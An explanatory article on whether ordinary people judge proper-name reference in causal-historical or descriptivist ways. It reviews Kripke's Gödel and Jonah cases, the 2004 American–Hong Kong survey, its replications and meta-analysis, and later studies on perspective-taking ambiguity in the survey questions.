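# Experimental evidence on whether ordinary people use causal or descriptive reference

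## Two accounts of how names refer, and the stories that separate them

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. In the sentence "Barack Obama is a Democrat", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), the name "Barack Obama" refers to one particular man, and the truth of the sentence depends on him. Philosophers disagree about what makes a name refer to one thing rather than another. According to descriptivism, a name refers to whatever uniquely or best fits the description speakers associate with it. According to its main rival, the causal-historical account, a name refers to the thing people first gave it to, and a chain of speakers who passed the name on connects later uses to that thing.

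The best-known arguments in this dispute rest on short stories from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures he gave in 1970. For decades philosophers relied on their own judgments about these stories. Since 2004, when a survey compared American students with students in Hong Kong, experimenters have also presented the stories to people without philosophical training, and the answers have varied.

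### Descriptivism

People often talk about others they have never met and could not point to. If a listener asks who Napoleon was, the speaker will say something like "the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo". Descriptivists hold that such a description also determines whom the speaker was talking about. Kripke attributed this view to the logicians Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, although Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, notes that it is unclear whether either man held exactly this theory.

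Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, reduce descriptivism to two theses:

- Competent speakers associate a description with every name, and the description specifies a set of properties.
- A name refers to an object exactly when that object alone satisfies the description, or satisfies it better than anything else does. If nothing satisfies the description at all, or many things do, the name refers to nothing.

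The words "or better than anything else" allow for some mistakes in the description. In the 1950s John Searle and Peter Strawson replaced the single description with a cluster of descriptions, so that a name could refer to someone who fit most of them. Kripke compared the properties in the cluster to voting shareholders in a company, since some count more than others in determining the referent and a few may not count at all.

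Descriptivism explains how a speaker can clear up which of two men named Boris she means, since she only has to give the description she had in mind. It also explains why astronomers made a discovery when they found that Hesperus, seen in the evening, is Phosphorus, seen in the morning. If the two names had no content beyond the planet Venus, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be uninformative. For descriptivists, it means that one object satisfies two different descriptions.

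The weak point of the descriptive account is how much it requires speakers to know. Many people who have heard of Richard Feynman can say only that he was "a physicist or something", which is true of thousands of people. Yet when one of them asks "Who is Feynman?", the question seems to be about Feynman.

### The causal-historical account

Kripke's alternative starts from the way names spread. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends. The friends mention the child to others, and the name travels from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of this chain can use the name to refer to that person without being able to pick him out from others, and without remembering who supplied the name. Machery and colleagues state this account in two theses as well:

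- Someone introduces a name in order to refer to an individual. The name goes on referring to that individual as long as a chain of users, each of whom acquired it from an earlier one, links present uses to its introduction.
- Speakers may associate descriptions with the name, but after its introduction those descriptions play no part in fixing the referent, which may fail to satisfy them entirely.

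The second thesis applies only after a name has been introduced. Kripke allowed that the first user may pick out the bearer with a description, as the London police did when they used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. The account is causal in the sense that reference depends on the chain of communication. As Raatikainen points out, it does not make a name refer to whatever caused someone to utter it. A friend's question may cause a person to say "Aristotle", but the name does not refer to the friend.

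Not every causal chain preserves a name's reference. If a man hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark, the pet's name is causally connected to the emperor but refers to the aardvark. Kripke therefore required that someone who learns a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. He admitted that he was offering a better picture than the descriptivists', not a full set of conditions. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, stresses that people usually go on encountering the bearer after the first naming, and that each encounter ties the name to its bearer again. Part of his reason is that a name's reference can change over time, even though the fact of its first bestowal cannot.

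### The Gödel case

For most names the two accounts give the same referent, because the person who received the name also fits the description commonly associated with it. To test the accounts against each other, Kripke needed a case in which the description does not fit the person who received the name.

Kripke chose the example of Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved that arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, that any consistent and workable list of axioms leaves some truths about numbers unprovable). Many people know nothing else about him. Kripke asked his audience to imagine that the theorem was actually proved by a man named Schmidt, who later died in Vienna under mysterious circumstances. In the story, Schmidt's friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was credited with the result. An ordinary speaker who knows nothing of this then uses the name "Gödel".

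The speaker associates "Gödel" with the description "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". In the story, only Schmidt satisfies that description, so descriptivism predicts that the speaker's uses of "Gödel" refer to Schmidt.

On the causal-historical account, by contrast, "Gödel" refers to the man who took the manuscript. His parents gave him the name, and other people passed it along until it reached the speaker. The false belief about the theorem was passed along with the name, but it doesn't affect what the name refers to.

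The two accounts also assign different truth values to what the speaker says. "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" is true on the descriptivist account, because the name refers to Schmidt, who did prove it, and false on the causal-historical account. "Gödel took credit for another man's work" is false on the descriptivist account and true on the causal-historical one. An experimenter can therefore ask either whom the name refers to or whether a sentence containing it is true.

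Kripke flatly rejected the suggestion that speakers in this situation would be talking about Schmidt, answering, "We simply are not." He also denied that the example was unusual. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for the natural numbers, though Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first. Others know Columbus only as the first European to reach America, a description that fits some Norseman better. Descriptivism would imply that these people are talking about Dedekind and the Norseman when they use these names. Perhaps more awkwardly, it would also make their mistaken historical claims true.

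### The Jonah case

A description can also be true of nobody. In the Hebrew Bible, the prophet Jonah spends time inside a big fish and then preaches in Nineveh. Kripke cited biblical scholars who regard these events as legend but hold that the legend grew up around a real prophet. Suppose they are right and a speaker knows only the legend.

On the descriptivist account, "Jonah" refers to whoever did most of the deeds in the story, since those are what the speaker associates with the name. Nobody did most of them, so the name refers to nobody and "Jonah existed" is false. On the causal-historical account, the name refers to the prophet because speakers got it through a chain of storytellers going back to him. "Jonah existed" is then true, and the things people say about him are mistakes.

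In the Gödel case, participants choose which of two men the name refers to, while in the Jonah case they choose between one man and no one. An experimenter using the Jonah case must also make clear that the real prophet did none of what the legend describes. Many descriptivists let a name refer to whoever satisfies most of the description, so if he had at least gone to Nineveh, a descriptivist might still count him as the referent. It must also be clear that the legend began with a real person, because if it was pure invention, the name would have no referent on the causal-historical account either.

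Kripke also noticed that people can properly say "the Jonah of the book never existed" while accepting that Jonah himself did, just as they can say that the Hitler of Nazi propaganda never existed. A survey participant who answers that a speaker is talking about a fictional character may mean it in this sense, without thinking that the name fails to refer.

### What a name refers to and whom a speaker has in mind

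Two neighbours see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. "What is Jones doing?" asks one. "Raking the leaves," says the other. In one sense they are talking about Smith, since he is the man they are looking at. But the name "Jones" still refers to Jones, so if Jones is asleep indoors, it is false that Jones is raking the leaves.

In this example from Kripke, Jones is the semantic referent of the name, the person it stands for in the language. Smith is the speaker's referent, the person these speakers have in mind on this occasion. Kripke developed the distinction in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). Some philosophers still reject it. For example, Bianchi (2019) argues in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project* that Kripke's reasons do not show that there are two kinds of reference.

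The distinction matters for the Gödel case because descriptivism and the causal-historical account are theories of semantic reference. Suppose a logician remarks that Gödel used a clever argument in one step of the proof. She is interested in whoever wrote the proof, and Kripke conceded that in some sense she may be referring to that person, who in the story is Schmidt. But he denied that this made the name ambiguous. He thought that once she learned the facts, she would withdraw the remark and stop using "Gödel" in that way, just as the neighbours would stop saying "Jones" once the man with the rake turned round. Someone who accepts the causal-historical account could therefore still answer "Schmidt" when asked whom a speaker is talking about.

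### Descriptivism after Kripke

Descriptivists could respond by replacing "the man who proved the theorem" with "the man whom most people credit with the theorem", which fits Gödel and not Schmidt. Kripke gave two objections. First, most people might by now know the truth about Peano and credit Dedekind, while one ill-informed speaker still uses "Peano" for Peano and believes something false about him. Second, if everyone uses the name for the man whom everyone credits, the rule is circular, because people cannot credit a man with a theorem without already referring to him.

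A more thorough revision builds the causal chain into the description. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) argued for causal descriptivism, on which the descriptions attached to a word may mention the speaker's own uses of the word and their causal sources. In the Gödel story, the speaker's description might be "the man from whom my use of the name 'Gödel' descends". The man who took the manuscript satisfies it and Schmidt does not, so this form of descriptivism agrees with Kripke about the case. Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality* reports that Lewis suggested Kripke's examples point the way to a more adequate descriptivism. Lewis wrote that causal descriptivism works wherever causal theories work. He preferred it because he thought descriptions of the older kind sometimes do better than causal ones and can join them in the same cluster.

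This agreement is easy to reach, which is one reason to be suspicious of it. Kripke credited Robert Nozick with observing that any correct theory of reference that doesn't itself use the notion of reference would supply a description that only the referent satisfies. In that sense, descriptivism could hardly be false. Raatikainen objects that causal descriptions cannot give a name its initial reference, because there are no earlier uses to trace when the name is first given. The objection has force against causal descriptivism as a complete theory, but it leaves open whether later speakers rely on such descriptions, which is the part of the theory relevant to survey participants reading about Gödel.

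### Continuity rules

Observers once gave the name Phosphorus to a bright point of light that appears before sunrise, and they described it as the morning star. It turned out to be the planet Venus. People kept using the name for the same object and dropped the belief that it was a star, rather than concluding that Phosphorus did not exist.

In doing so they followed a continuity rule, which determines what, in a new understanding of the world, counts as the thing they had named or valued under the old one. The two accounts of reference suggest different rules. On the causal account, the name refers to the object that observers were looking at when they introduced it, which is Venus. On a strict descriptive account it refers to nothing, because no star fits the description, though a looser version that accepts the best fit also picks out Venus. Loosening the description does not make the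 two accounts agree in the Gödel case, where the causal chain leads to the man who took the manuscript and the description fits Schmidt. Similar questions arise for words such as "water", which Hilary Putnam examined with a story about a twin of the Earth, and for an AI system that must work out what people's values apply to after its own model of the world has changed.

### What an experiment would have to measure

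According to Hansen (2015), in *Experimental Philosophy of Language*, the speaker in a test case must associate the name with a description that is false of the original bearer, while a causal chain still connects the speaker's use to that bearer. Experimenters classify a response as causal-historical if the participant chooses the original bearer, and as descriptivist if the participant chooses whoever satisfies the description, or nobody if no one does. Because these labels are based only on which theory predicts the response, they don't show how the participant arrived at it.

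The question put to participants has to be about semantic reference. "Whom is John talking about?" can mean "whom does the name stand for when John uses it?" or "whom does John have in mind?", and a participant who takes it the second way may choose Schmidt for reasons unrelated to descriptivism. Researchers can also test semantic reference by asking whether John's sentence is true, or by observing how participants use the name themselves once they know the facts.

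Even a clear result on the Gödel story bears only on some forms of descriptivism. Machery and colleagues use the word only for the traditional versions, with good reason, because causal descriptivism also predicts the causal-historical answer to that story. Kripke described a case that can separate his account from one version of causal descriptivism. A speaker picks up "Cicero" from people who use it for the Roman orator, but later comes to believe that he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The name now refers to the spy if its reference depends on the speaker's description, "the man Jones calls Cicero", but still refers to the orator if it depends on the actual chain of speakers. A version that uses a description such as "whoever my use of this name in fact comes from" also picks out the orator, so no choice between the two men could count against it. An experimenter would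 need independent evidence that speakers have such a description in mind.

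## The 2004 survey of American and Hong Kong students, and its replications

Most philosophers, including many of his opponents, agreed with Kripke about the Gödel and Schmidt case. In 2004 Machery and colleagues tested whether people in different cultures do as well. They gave undergraduates in New Jersey and Hong Kong two stories modelled on the Gödel case and two modelled on the Jonah case. The American students gave more causal-historical answers to the Gödel stories than the Hong Kong students did. Most later surveys comparing Western and East Asian participants have found a difference in the same direction, but at least one careful replication did not.

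### A prediction from cultural psychology

Machery and colleagues expected a difference because of work by the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his collaborators, who had compared Westerners with Chinese, Japanese and Korean participants. Nisbett's group reported differences in perception, attention and memory, and in how people explain events and categorize things. They called the typical Western pattern analytic thought, in which people detach an object from its surroundings, attend to its attributes and apply rules about its category. In holistic thought, which they found more common among East Asians, people attend to the whole scene and to the relations between an object and its setting.

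One finding in this literature was that East Asians were more inclined to classify things by similarity, while Westerners paid more attention to causes. Only the causal-historical account of names makes reference depend on a causal connection, so Machery and colleagues predicted that Westerners would tend to give causal-historical answers and East Asians descriptivist ones.

They accepted that "Western" and "East Asian" are crude labels for very diverse populations. They thought this did not undermine the experiment, because a difference that appears even between such rough groups should be stronger between better-defined ones.

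### The four stories

The researchers surveyed 40 students at Rutgers University and 42 at the University of Hong Kong in classrooms. They used a demographic questionnaire to exclude non-Western students at Rutgers and non-Chinese students in Hong Kong, which left 31 Western and 41 Chinese participants. Everyone read the stories in English, which the Hong Kong students spoke fluently. Each student responded to all four stories, and the order varied.

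The first story closely followed Kripke's, with a speaker named John who has learned about Gödel's theorem in college. Participants had to decide whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about "the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" or the person who took the manuscript and claimed the credit. Students who thought the question unclear or the name ambiguous had no third option.

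The second Gödel story had a Chinese setting. Ivy, a high-school student in Hong Kong, has heard only one thing about Tsu Ch'ung Chih, that he was the first to determine the precise times of the solstices. In the story, he actually stole the discovery from an astronomer who died soon after making it.

The Jonah stories were much longer. In one of them, German pupils learn that Attila was a merciless king who expelled the Romans and founded Germany. Nobody did these things. The legend grew out of tales about Raditra, a gentle nobleman who ruled a small territory in what is now Poland. As peasants retold the tales, they changed both the events and the name. "Raditra" became "Attila" through forms such as "Aditra" and "Arrita". Participants chose whether a German pupil who mentions Attila is talking about Raditra or about a fictional person. The other story was about Chan Wai Man, a legendary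 nobleman who robbed the rich and gave to the poor. The real man behind that legend was a helpful monk with a different name.

### What the students answered

Each causal-historical answer scored one point, so a student could score between 0 and 2 on each pair of stories. The table gives the mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Stories | Western students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
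| Gödel | 1.13 (0.88) | 0.63 (0.84) |
| Jonah | 1.23 (0.96) | 1.32 (0.76) |

The Western and Chinese students' answers to the Gödel stories differed significantly at the 5% level. On the story about Gödel himself, 58% of the Western students and 29% of the Chinese students gave the causal-historical answer (Li 2021, *The Origin of Cross-Cultural Differences in Referential Intuitions*). On the Tsu Ch'ung Chih story, the gap was smaller and only just reached significance.

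A pilot study with two other Gödel-type stories had shown a larger difference. The 19 Western students, at the College of Charleston, averaged 1.42, and the 32 students in Hong Kong averaged 0.65.

The main statistical test was poorly suited to the data. Machery and colleagues added up yes-or-no answers from different stories and compared the group means with a t-test, which is designed for continuous measurements. In *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020) call this the worst flaw in the original analysis. It probably had little effect on the result, because Machery and colleagues also tested each Gödel story separately, using a suitable test, and found a significant difference both times.

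Neither group was close to unanimous. More than two in five of the Western answers to the Gödel stories were descriptivist, and nearly a third of the Chinese answers were causal-historical. Machery and colleagues raised the possibility that the same person might give different kinds of answer on different occasions. Their standard deviations suggest that this was uncommon within a single sitting. If each student's answers to the two Gödel stories had been independent, the standard deviations would have been about 0.70 for the Western group and 0.66 for the Chinese group. The observed values are higher, so students tended to answer both stories the same way.

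The Jonah result went against the prediction. The Hong Kong students are also hard to describe simply as descriptivists, because they mostly chose Schmidt in the Gödel story but the real nobleman or monk in the Jonah stories. Machery and colleagues suggested that the Jonah stories may have been too long and complicated to produce interpretable answers, or that participants in both groups may have been reluctant to say that someone was talking about nobody, because this seems an uncharitable way to interpret a speaker.

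The second explanation is plausible, and if it is right, Jonah stories are a poor test of descriptivism in any population. The changes of name are another difficulty, because a participant who accepts the causal-historical account might still wonder whether "Attila" is the name people once gave to Raditra or a new one.

### Repeating the survey

Li lists seven papers, published between 2009 and 2020, that replicated the cultural difference on Gödel-type stories. Most changed the original materials to address objections. For example, Beebe and Undercoffer's *Individual and Cross-Cultural Differences in Semantic Intuitions* (2016) reports that the difference remained after controls for the point of view from which participants read the story, the order in which they learned the facts and how they interpreted what the characters said. More recently, an online project with over 2,000 Mandarin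 speakers again found the difference on the Gödel story, but no consistent difference on a Jonah story.

The best-known failure to replicate the 2004 survey comes from a project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy once each. In *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2018), Cova, Strickland and colleagues report that more than 70% of the studies replicated, but the 2004 survey did not. Van Dongen's team ran this replication with all four original stories and 181 participants. They changed only the samples, and their Western participants were Dutch. In a later appraisal of the study's quality, van Dongen and a colleague noted that it had not treated the Western and East Asian groups identically, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled.

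Cova and colleagues pointed out that other researchers had replicated the original finding several times, and they did not conclude that it was false. But their failure to replicate it fitted a wider pattern in their results. About 90% of the 31 studies that varied the content of a story replicated, but only one of the four studies of differences between groups of people did. In those four, the average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.29 in the original studies to 0.12 in the replications.

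Machery, a member of the replication project, disputed this comparison in the comments under *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He called the failed replication of his survey an outlier and said that four studies were too few for a general conclusion. He also argued that the replications were less sensitive than they appeared. The project's teams had chosen sample sizes to give them a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But published effects tend to be too large, because a small study reaches significance only when it happens to find a big difference.

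This objection has some merit. The difference on the Gödel stories in 2004 was about 0.6 standard deviations. A study of 181 people in two equal groups would almost certainly detect a difference of that size, but it would detect a difference half that size only about half the time.

In the same discussion, the philosopher Justin Sytsma suggested that the original wording was at fault. He and Jonathan Livengood had given the 2004 question to three samples of Americans, of whom 39.4%, 42.9% and 39.7% gave the causal-historical answer, compared with an average of 56.5% of the Western students in 2004. If the true Western figure for this wording is near 40%, comparisons with East Asian participants would often find very little difference. Sytsma thought the cultural difference was real and that versions with a clarified question had replicated well.

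Joshua Knobe, another philosopher in the discussion, said that many reported differences between demographic groups had failed to replicate. He cited Machery's own later work, which challenged a supposed cultural difference in judgments about knowledge. Differences of that kind had helped motivate the 2004 survey, but Knobe considered its finding about reference an exception.

### Pooling the studies

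Van Dongen and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They searched 482 records of works that cited the 2004 paper, up to 2017, and added a few studies they knew of from elsewhere. To qualify, a study had to have Western or East Asian participants and offer a choice between a causal-historical and a descriptivist answer. Thirteen studies qualified, with a total of 61 probes (versions of a story with its question) and 8,959 answers from 4,691 participants.

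Most of the Western participants were American, and most of the East Asian participants came from Hong Kong, although some studies tested people in France, the Netherlands, Japan and Mongolia. The 2004 survey is one of the thirteen, so the pooled figures are not an independent check on it.

Van Dongen and colleagues analysed all the probes together and then separately analysed the Gödel probes that kept the original design. For each set, they estimated the share of causal-historical answers in each population and the relative risk, here the Western share divided by the East Asian share. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference.

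| Causal-historical answers | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western share, all probes | 58% | 52–62% | 35–77% |
| Western share, original Gödel design | 55% | 50–59% | 35–77% (doubtful) |
| East Asian share, all probes | 50% | 41–59% | 19–80% |
| East Asian share, original Gödel design | 36% | 32–41% | 26–48% |
| Relative risk, all probes | 1.18 | 1.09–1.27 | 0.96–1.44 |
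| Relative risk, original Gödel design | 1.36 | 1.20–1.54 | 1.03–1.80 |

The relative risk of 1.36 is a better guide to the size of the cultural difference than the ratio of the two shares (55 divided by 36, or about 1.5), because it uses only probes that both populations answered. The shares also include probes that researchers gave to only one population.

On the original Gödel story, Westerners give more causal-historical answers on average than East Asians, but they are much less united than Kripke's "We simply are not" suggests. Only slightly more than half of their answers are causal-historical, and the confidence interval reaches down to 50%, so the data do not firmly establish even a bare majority. East Asians lean more clearly to one side, giving descriptivist answers almost two-thirds of the time. This tendency depends heavily on the Gödel story, because East Asian answers divide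 evenly when all probes are combined.

Van Dongen and colleagues give a prediction interval of 35% to 77% for Western answers to the original Gödel design. This is identical to their interval for all probes, probably because of a copying error. Results varied much less among the Gödel probes than across the full set, so the Gödel interval should be narrower. It would still include 50%, because the confidence interval does and a prediction interval is never narrower than the corresponding confidence interval. But their judgment that the interval is too wide to support a useful prediction may rest on the wrong numbers.

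The second figure covers the probes other than Gödel stories, most of which were Jonah stories. For these the paper gives a relative risk of 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.20. These numbers make sense as natural logarithms but not as ratios. A ratio of two shares cannot be negative, and a ratio of 0.08 would mean that Westerners gave causal-historical answers less than a tenth as often as East Asians. Converted back from logarithms, the numbers give a relative risk of about 1.08, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.22, which agrees with the paper's statement that there was no cultural difference on these probes.

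### Why a real difference can disappear in the next study

The confidence interval in the last row of the table, 1.20 to 1.54, is for the average relative risk across studies. It excludes 1, which is good evidence of a difference on average. The prediction interval, 1.03 to 1.80, is for the relative risk that a new study might find with its own setting, participants and procedures.

The two can be far apart because studies differ from one another by more than chance. In simplified form, a meta-analysis of this kind treats the result of each study as a sum:

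result = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average effect over all studies, u is the amount by which the true effect in this particular study departs from the average, and e is the error that comes from testing a limited number of people. Suppose that s is the standard error of the estimate of μ and that τ is the standard deviation of u. The intervals are then roughly:

- confidence interval: μ ± 1.96 × s
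- prediction interval: μ ± 1.96 × √(τ² + s²)

For a relative risk, the calculation uses logarithms. Adding studies shrinks s and narrows the confidence interval, but it does not shrink τ, because τ measures how much the studies really differ. If τ were large, the prediction interval would stay wide even with thousands of studies.

The prediction interval formula leaves out e, the new study's sampling error, so an actual result can vary even more. Suppose a new study has 90 people in each group and uses one Gödel story, and 36% of the East Asian participants give the causal-historical answer. At the average relative risk of 1.36, the expected Western share is 49%, and the study would find a significant difference only about four times in ten. In a setting near the bottom of the prediction interval, the Western share would be 37%, and the study would almost certainly find no significant difference.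 Near the top, the share would be 65%, and the study would almost always find one.

Van Dongen and colleagues explain their own earlier failure to replicate the result with Dutch participants by variation between studies. If the average difference is real but its size varies, we should expect an occasional null result. For the same reason, a single significant result, including the one from 2004, is a poor guide to how large the difference will be elsewhere.

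The pooled average also depends on the quality of the studies behind it. Van Dongen and colleagues found no sign of suppressed negative results in plots that can reveal them, but such methods can miss the problem. More worryingly, none of the thirteen studies was shown to have representative samples or groups matched for age and sex, and none reported evidence that its questions were a valid and reliable measure. A difference between students at two universities could reflect differences in education or background as well as culture.

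### Explanations of the difference

If differences in design explained why the studies disagree, they might also help explain the cultural difference. Van Dongen and colleagues examined design factors including the language of the questionnaire and the wording of the question. These factors accounted for about 47% of the variation in Western answers and 64% of the variation in East Asian ones. But no factor was significant in both of these analyses and in the direct comparison of the two populations. The first two analyses each had around twenty factors and only about fifty probes, so the models may largely have been fitting noise.

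The hypothesis about styles of thought has little direct support, as Machery and colleagues acknowledged in 2004. Their results were consistent with the hypothesis but did not test it, because they had not varied how much attention participants paid to causes.

Gary Ostertag argues in *The 'Gödel' effect* (2013) that the hypothesis does not explain the answers at all. He says the prediction makes sense only if Kripke used the Gödel case both to refute descriptivism and to establish a causal theory, and that Kripke meant it only as a refutation. A participant can be sure that John is not talking about Schmidt without knowing what connects the name to Gödel. Someone who never thinks about causal chains could therefore still give the causal-historical answer, and a stronger interest in causes would not be needed to explain why Westerners choose it more often.

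Another reason for doubt is that Nisbett's distinction could just as easily support the opposite prediction. Analytic thinkers are supposed to classify an object by its attributes, using rules such as "the name belongs to whoever proved the theorem". Holistic thinkers are supposed to attend to relations between an object and its setting, and a chain of speakers who pass on a name is such a relation. On this reading, East Asians should have given more causal-historical answers. Since either result would fit the hypothesis, the one observed does little to support it.

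Other explanations concern the question that participants had to answer. Machery and colleagues noted that they had worded the question almost identically in every Gödel story, and that the two groups might have understood it differently. Sytsma and Livengood asked whether participants were answering from John's point of view. Barry Lam (2010) gave Cantonese speakers a questionnaire in Chinese.

Islam and Baggio's *Kripkeans of the world, unite!* (2020) discusses the distinction between semantic reference and speaker's reference. They tested participants from Norway and Bangladesh with modified stories, 75 in English and 60 in their native languages, and found a cultural difference like the one in the 2004 survey. Since Bangladesh is in South Asia, this is some evidence that the explanation need not be anything particular to East Asia, although the samples were small.

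Islam and Baggio also examined the participants who had not given causal-historical answers. Nearly all of them answered as one would expect if they were thinking about whom the speaker had in mind, and their answers did not fit a descriptivist theory. If this is right, the Norwegian and Bangladeshi participants differed in how often they took the question to be about the speaker instead of the name, not in their theories of what names refer to.

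## Whose point of view the question asks about

The 2004 survey asked whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is "talking about" the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic or the person who took the manuscript. Both the phrase "talking about" and the descriptions of the two men are ambiguous, so someone who accepts the causal-historical account could still give the descriptivist answer. If East Asian participants did this more often than Western ones, the surveys would show a cultural difference unrelated to how names refer.

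### Two routes to the descriptivist answer

A person's knowledge affects which man the descriptions seem to fit. The narrator and the reader know that Schmidt discovered the theorem and that Gödel took the manuscript. John believes that a man called Gödel discovered the theorem and doesn't know about the theft. In *A New Perspective Concerning Experiments on Semantic Intuitions*, Sytsma and Livengood (2010) called this ambiguity epistemic because it concerns whose knowledge the participant should go by.

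Suppose a participant thinks that the name refers to the man who was given it, and answers from John's point of view. She chooses the option that describes this man as John thinks of him, "the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic". She means Gödel, but the researchers record a descriptivist answer. A descriptivist taking John's point of view would choose the same option, so answers from that point of view cannot distinguish the two accounts.

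The phrase "talking about" is ambiguous between speaker's reference and semantic reference, as the philosophers Kirk Ludwig (2007) and Max Deutsch (2009) objected. In *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition*, Heck suggests that participants answer by imagining something John would typically say, such as "Gödel must have studied really hard". John would be admiring whoever worked out the proof. A participant might therefore say that John is talking about Schmidt, while still believing that the name refers to Gödel.

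A participant who takes John's point of view and one who is thinking of speaker's reference both choose the descriptivist option, but the first means Gödel and the second means Schmidt. A single change of wording may therefore not fix both problems. Clarifying who did what in the story helps with the descriptions but leaves "talking about" as unclear as before.

### Rewording the question

Sytsma and Livengood kept the Gödel story unchanged and wrote three new versions of the question. One asked whom John thinks he is talking about, and another asked whom he is "actually" talking about. The third clarified the "actually" question. It added an instruction to accept the story as true, and described Schmidt as the person who, "unbeknownst to John", discovered the theorem and Gödel as the person "widely believed" to have discovered it.

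Some American participants answered only one version, while others answered all four. Li gives these percentages of causal-historical answers:

| Version of the question | One version each | All four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4% | 42.9% |
| John's perspective | 22% | 31.4% |
| Narrator's perspective | 57.4% | 57.1% |
| Clarified narrator's perspective | about 74% | 74.3% |

The share of causal-historical answers to the same story ranged from 22% to 74%, depending on the question. Many Americans who gave the descriptivist answer in earlier surveys may therefore not have held a descriptivist view of names.

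Besides changing the point of view, the clarified version adds to Gödel's option the fact that people believe he discovered the theorem, which is close to the description John associates with the name. A participant who was only looking for a mention of the discovery would now find one in both options, which may explain some of the rise from 57% to 74%.

Sytsma and Livengood concluded that the ambiguity accounted for much of the variation in the 2004 survey. Their results support this for the variation among Americans, but they had not tested any East Asian participants, so they could not say whether the ambiguity also explained the difference between cultures.

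### The same questions in Japan

In *Reference in the Land of the Rising Sun*, Sytsma, Livengood and colleagues (2014) gave the four questions to 596 Americans online, and then gave Japanese translations to 221 people in classrooms at five Japanese universities. To check the translations, they had them translated back into English and gave the resulting versions to another 583 Americans. Each participant answered one question. The table gives approximate percentages of causal-historical answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

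| Version of the question | Americans, original English | Japanese | Americans, retranslated English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% (47–62%) | 30% (20–42%) | 60% (51–68%) |
| John's perspective | 31% (24–40%) | 31% (19–45%) | 20% (14–28%) |
| Narrator's perspective | 57% (49–65%) | 39% (26–54%) | 67% (59–75%) |
| Clarified narrator's perspective | 69% (60–76%) | 41% (28–56%) | 57% (48–65%) |

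The American answers again depended heavily on the point of view. The Japanese answers varied much less, and the variation was not statistically significant. The Japanese sample was smaller, but that alone does not explain the lack of significance. In simulations, Sytsma and colleagues found that a sample of that size would have detected an effect as large as the American one about 93% of the time.

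The cultural difference was about 25 percentage points on the original question and 28 on the clarified one. If the ambiguity about perspective explained the difference, and the rewording removed that ambiguity, the difference should have shrunk. There was no cultural difference on the question about what John thinks.

The American samples were older than the Japanese one and included many more women. Sytsma and colleagues repeatedly drew American subsamples with equal numbers of men and women, and the difference on the clarified question was significant every time. Age did not predict the Americans' answers. These checks did not cover education, which could matter when comparing students in university classrooms with people who answer surveys online.

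The translation was also imperfect because the Japanese answer options left out the words "the story says", which had reminded English readers to go by the narrator's facts. But the retranslated English left them out too, and Americans still went from 20% when asked about John's perspective to 67% when asked about the narrator's. So the missing words do not explain why the Japanese answers changed so little.

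Most of the Japanese participants may have judged that the name referred to Schmidt, which is the obvious reading of their answers, or they may have taken John's point of view throughout, whatever the wording. Both would produce much the same answers. Their agreement with the Americans on the question about John's beliefs fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

### Perspective-taking as the source of the difference

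Li doubts that the rewordings removed the ambiguity. Readers can still take "actually talking about" as a question about John's intentions. The story is also hard to follow because it jumps from John's present beliefs to a secret in the past and back.

A 2007 psychology experiment by Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar also gave reason to expect Chinese participants to take John's point of view. A participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of a grid of objects, some of which only the participant could see. If the director asked for "the small candle", the participant had to ignore an even smaller one that was hidden from the director. Chinese participants did this almost without error and much faster than Americans. A later analysis of the same data found that both groups were drawn to the hidden object at first, but the Chinese participants corrected themselves sooner.

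Li wrote four new stories and told the events in chronological order. In one, a shy strongman named Basil builds a town's hospital in a single night and leaves without telling anyone. The mayor sees a builder named Flint inside and gives him the credit. Flint cannot hear or speak, so he cannot correct the mistake. Years later, a girl named Emily learns at school that Flint built the hospital, and repeats it. The stories had three versions:

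- In the original version, Emily answers a question from a member of her family, and participants say whether she is right.
- In the internal version, she answers her teacher, who shares the town's false belief. Participants say whether the teacher will give her extra credit.
- In the external version, a puppet named Kermit, who has read the whole story, says that Flint built the hospital. Participants say whether Kermit is right.

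Each participant read all four stories in one version. In the original version, "no" is the causal-historical answer, because Flint did not build the hospital. The table gives the percentage of "no" answers, with the number of participants in brackets.

| Version | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% (38) | 32% (38) |
| Internal | 33% (40) | 23% (30) |
| External | 95% (38) | 85% (34) |

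Li then gave 73 other Chinese participants one story in each version. They answered "no" 44% of the time in the original version, 12% in the internal and 77% in the external, so the same people could switch points of view. Li concluded that most of the cultural difference comes from how people handle the ambiguous version. Americans tend to judge Emily by what they themselves know, while Chinese participants tend to judge her by what she knows.

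The percentages alone do not favour this explanation over descriptivism. A descriptivist would say that Emily is right, because when she says "Flint" she refers to the person who built the hospital, and would expect the teacher to give her credit. But a descriptivist would say that Kermit is wrong, because he knows that Flint was not the builder and no longer associates that description with the name. The Chinese answers follow this pattern. Li accepts that the internal and external results are compatible with any theory of reference.

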